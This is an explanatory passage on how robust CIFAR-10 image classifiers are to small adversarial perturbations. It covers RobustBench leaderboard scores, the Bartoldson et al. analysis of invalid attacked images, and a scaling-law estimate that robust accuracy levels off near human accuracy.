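The leaderboard RobustBench tests published networks with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attacks, and adds results from stronger attacks where they exist. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 (about 0.031), its top network has an accuracy of 93.68% on unperturbed images and 73.71% under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) introduced this network, which was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the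 usual data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher top score of 75.28%, for a modified version of the same network. RobustBench lowers that score to 73.10% after an attack adapted to the modification. For comparison, an influential adversarially trained network from 2018 reaches 44.04%, and an ordinary network reaches 0%.

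With the measured separation of 0.212, a classifier could avoid all failures on these images even at more than three times this radius. At this radius, the best network fails on 26.3% of them, including 6.3% that it gets wrong without any attack. Separation also means that a classifier could be robust without losing accuracy, but Bunzel finds that the ten most robust networks are on average 5.85 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images than the best ordinary network.

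Part of the shortfall comes from attacks that produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues used human labellers and the language model GPT-4 to examine the 2,629 attacked images that their network misclassified. They judged 727 of these, about 7% of the test set, to be invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had added something that looked like another class. The invalid images lie within 0.031 of real ones, although no two training images with different labels are closer than 0.212.

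This 7% is direct evidence that perturbations within the usual radius do not always preserve the true label. It is not an estimate of φ, because some of the invalid images are unclear rather than members of another class, and the attack was designed to fool a network, not to change what people see. Better training or more data might remove many of the other 1,902 failures (19% of the test set), which are on images that still show their original class.

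Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to predict how robust accuracy would improve with more computation and better synthetic data. The predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%, close to the average human accuracy of 90.46% in their study. If that limit is real, about a tenth of the test images will remain vulnerable at this radius however well a network is trained.
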